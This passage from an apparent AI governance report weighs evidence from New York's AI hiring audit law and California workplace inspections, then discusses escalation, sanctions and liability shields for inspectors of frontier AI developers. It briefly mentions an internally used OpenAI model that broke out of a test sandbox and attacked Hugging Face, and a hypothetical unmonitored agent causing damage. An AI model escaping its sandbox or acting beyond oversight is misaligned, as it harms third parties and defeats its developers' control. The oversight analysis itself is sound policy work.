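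Some employers were probably hiding bad results. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits fell below 0.8, although auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market score below that. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then chose not to post it. This may have been rational, since a published ratio of 0.7 could help an applicant sue for discrimination, while the city was unlikely to notice a missing audit.

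In December 2025 the State Comptroller, New York's chief public auditor, reported on the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law over the law's first two years. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the results. City officials relied on complaints, but 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the right department. Officials reviewed 32 companies' posted audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints.

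If only a quarter of complaints reached the department and officials recognised one problem in 17, about one valid complaint in 70 would lead to a finding. This is a rough illustration, because the two failures came from different parts of the department's work. The maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. An employer with a one in 70 chance of paying that full amount would expect to lose about $8,000, and less if nobody complained.

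Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that the law had led some employers to stop using the software, even though nobody was enforcing it. We don't know whether this helped applicants, because human recruiters may be more or less biased than the software.

### Workplace inspections in California

The evidence from workplace safety is more encouraging. Between 1996 and 2006, California's safety regulator, Cal/OSHA, randomly chose some workplaces in dangerous industries to inspect. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these with 409 similar workplaces that the regulator had not inspected. After an inspection, injuries fell by 9.4% and the cost of injuries by 26%, relative to the comparison group. The estimates are imprecise,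 with 95% confidence intervals of about 2% to 18% for injuries and 8% to 51% for costs.

Levine (2012) told a House subcommittee there was evidence that the improvement lasted at least five years, the longest period the researchers studied. They found no sign that inspections reduced sales, jobs or wages. About 4.4% of the inspected firms did not survive to 2006, compared with 5.6% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

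The researchers measured injuries through insurance claims because inspections often lead companies to keep better safety records, which can make injuries appear to rise. In the late 1980s, reported injury rates at very large factories more than doubled after federal officials fined a few of them millions of dollars for poor records. Similarly, if logged incidents at Calder doubled in the year after Pell arrived, Wren might be behaving worse, or the staff might have started recording more of them.

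The study was not quite the randomised trial that Levine called it. The researchers didn't know which workplaces had been in the regulator's draw, so they chose a comparison group by matching firms on industry, region and size. Inspectors also had some discretion over which of the selected workplaces they visited. The US Department of Labor therefore rates the study's causal evidence as moderate, although injuries in the two groups had followed similar trends before the inspections.

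### How far the two cases apply to AI

The two regimes differ in who decides whether to inspect. In New York the employer decides whether the law applies, hires the auditor and posts the result. In California the regulator chose the workplace, sent its own inspectors and had existing safety rules to enforce, so a firm could not avoid a bad result by declining to publish it.

But the regimes differ in so many ways that comparing them cannot show which difference mattered most, or that California's inspections succeeded because the inspectors were public employees. The studies also measured different things. Nobody knows whether New York's law reduced discrimination, so it would be wrong to conclude that the law achieved nothing.

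New York's problem of identifying who owes an audit is smaller for frontier AI, because a regulator can easily list the handful of leading developers. But a similar problem can arise within each company. If Calder decides which updates are "substantial" or which incidents are "serious", the absence of a report may mean that nothing happened or that Calder classified an update or incident as minor.

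The firms in the California study were very different from AI developers. They had 34 employees on average, and inspectors were probably familiar with many of their hazards. Levine suggests that a visit may work because the firm fixes a violation, learns something from the inspector or pays more attention to safety, but the study couldn't separate these effects. A firm can fix a violation only if there is a rule to violate, and AI often lacks such rules. Advice and greater attention to safety could help even under a voluntary scheme.

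It would also be hard to detect a similar improvement among AI developers. Suppose seven developers together had 140 serious incidents a year. A fall of 9.4% would prevent about 13. If incidents happened independently, the difference between two years would have a standard deviation of about 17 even if nothing had changed, so one year's figures would not be enough to detect the benefit. Counting outcomes would be of little use for disasters that might happen once in decades, so inspectors would have to track more frequent events, for example by measuring how quickly developers repair the faults they find.

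### Who should hear about a serious finding

An inspector can report a small bug to just the company staff they work with, which is quick. For anything serious, Charnock and colleagues recommend giving a named senior employee formal responsibility for the company's response. This stops the team under inspection from quietly deciding the matter itself. But the senior employee may lack the power to delay a launch, or may have a bonus that depends on the launch.

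The board has that power, and its independent members may be less attached to the launch date, but they also meet less often and may not understand the evidence. Brundage and colleagues would send boards the full, unredacted report so that management can't soften it. If the board does nothing, a government body can be a further recourse, provided it has the power to investigate or order repairs. Charnock and colleagues expect this route to be difficult while inspection remains voluntary, because developers may be reluctant to volunteer for inspections that could end with a report to the government.

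Publication reaches customers, investors and other researchers at once, but they can act on a finding only if they learn what it was. A bare statement that Pell inspected Calder might even reassure people who would be alarmed by the results. Charnock and colleagues therefore want inspectors to publish detailed reports at least every quarter. Calder would publish a reply saying which recommendations it accepts, when it will carry them out and why it rejects the rest. Readers could then use the next report to check whether Calder had done what it promised.

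The trigger for each step is still unsettled. A missed deadline is easier to prove than severity, which Calder and Pell may disagree about. Calder could set a date for each repair and show Pell evidence that it worked. If Calder missed the date, Pell would tell the board, and after a second missed date, the regulator. Pell should not wait for a missed date when people are in immediate danger. Individual inspectors also need legal protection if they report serious wrongdoing to the authorities, because their employer may not report it for fear of losing access.

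### What ignoring a finding could cost

| Sanction | Who can impose it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | Inspector or regulator | Works only if people read the report and can respond to it |
| Fine | Regulator or court | May be cheaper than the repair |
| Loss of a certificate | The body that issued it | Matters only if customers, insurers or the law value the certificate |
| Liability for harm | Court | Usually comes after the damage, and the victim needs evidence |
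| Halted release | Regulator or court with the legal power | Doesn't reach a model the company uses only internally |

To make a company act, a fine has to exceed what the company gains by waiting, after allowing for the chance that it never has to pay. If a repair would delay Wren by a month and cost Calder $50 million in sales, a certain fine of $1 million would not change the decision. A daily fine that grew until Calder finished the repair would give it more reason to act. The White House accord has no penalty, so it relies on embarrassment and the threat of lawsuits to make companies act.

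Lawsuits can also make inspection more useful. *Liability rules and standards*, from NTIA, an American government agency that advises on communications policy, points out that audit information can help people bring cases and companies defend themselves. If Pell warned Calder about its monitors in March and an unmonitored agent caused damage in May, Pell's report would be strong evidence that Calder knew of the risk. Calder would then have reason to fix the fault, but also reason not to commission another report. New York's employers seem to have faced this choice. *Null Compliance* recommends a common public repository for audits. If auditors had to file every completed audit there themselves, employers could not suppress those with bad results.

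If Calder is determined to go ahead, only a power to stop it can directly prevent harm. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* compares several proposals. GAAIA would let attorneys general ask a court to stop a dangerous deployment. Anthropic's proposal would let the government block or deter a model's deployment if third-party assessors found the risk unacceptable. OpenAI's would give the government only an advisory role. Requiring a court order protects developers better against a hostile official, but a judge may need weeks to understand evidence that a specialist regulator could assess in days.

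A compulsory evaluation can look stronger than it is. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposal under which the federal centre CAISI would have to evaluate models before release but could not block them. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead. For example, if CAISI had 30 days to evaluate Wren but too few inspectors to finish in under 40, Calder could release the model with a quarter of the work undone. The institute suggests that the pressure to act on findings would have to come from liability for severe harm, with no blanket exemption.

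None of the proposals to block releases would have stopped the OpenAI model that attacked Hugging Face, because the company was using it internally. A power to halt dangerous work would need to cover tests and training too. It could be narrow. For example, an order to disconnect a test from the internet until the company repaired the sandbox would have harmed OpenAI far less than the break-in did.

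### When a certificate becomes a shield

Supporters of voluntary certification want to offer companies something in return. Fathom, which promotes licensed verifiers, argues that companies would seek verification to gain a trusted signal and legal clarity. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reported that the group planned to bring back California's SB 813 in 2026 with changes to the type of legal protection companies would receive. The version that became law gives companies no presumption that they took reasonable care.

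Critics fear that such protection would leave victims worse off than having no inspection at all. Suppose Wren passes an audit in March and gives a hospital disastrous advice in September. If the law presumed that Calder had been careful, the patient's lawyers would have to prove otherwise, using records held mostly on Calder's servers. Calder might also have changed Wren several times since the audit. The certificate could also mislead people long before any lawsuit. Groves and colleagues cite a British survey in which 53% of respondents wrongly believed that AI tools already needed a certificate before going on sale.

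While inspection is voluntary, a developer that gains nothing from it may refuse. Some legal protection for developers that pass could bring in companies that would otherwise show outsiders nothing, and certification could require more care than a court normally would. The protection can also be a rebuttable presumption that the developer took reasonable care, so a patient who sues over a certified medical system could still win with good evidence.

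Protecting Calder from lawsuits in return for certification is reasonable only if the certificate is hard to get and readily revoked. The protection should cover only the risks the inspector examined, and it should end if Calder materially changes the system, withholds evidence or leaves a serious finding unrepaired. Victims' lawyers should be able to see the full report under court supervision. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would be a poor basis for this protection because a company can get one with very little work. Where the law makes inspection compulsory, the state doesn't need to offer the protection, because Calder can't refuse inspection.
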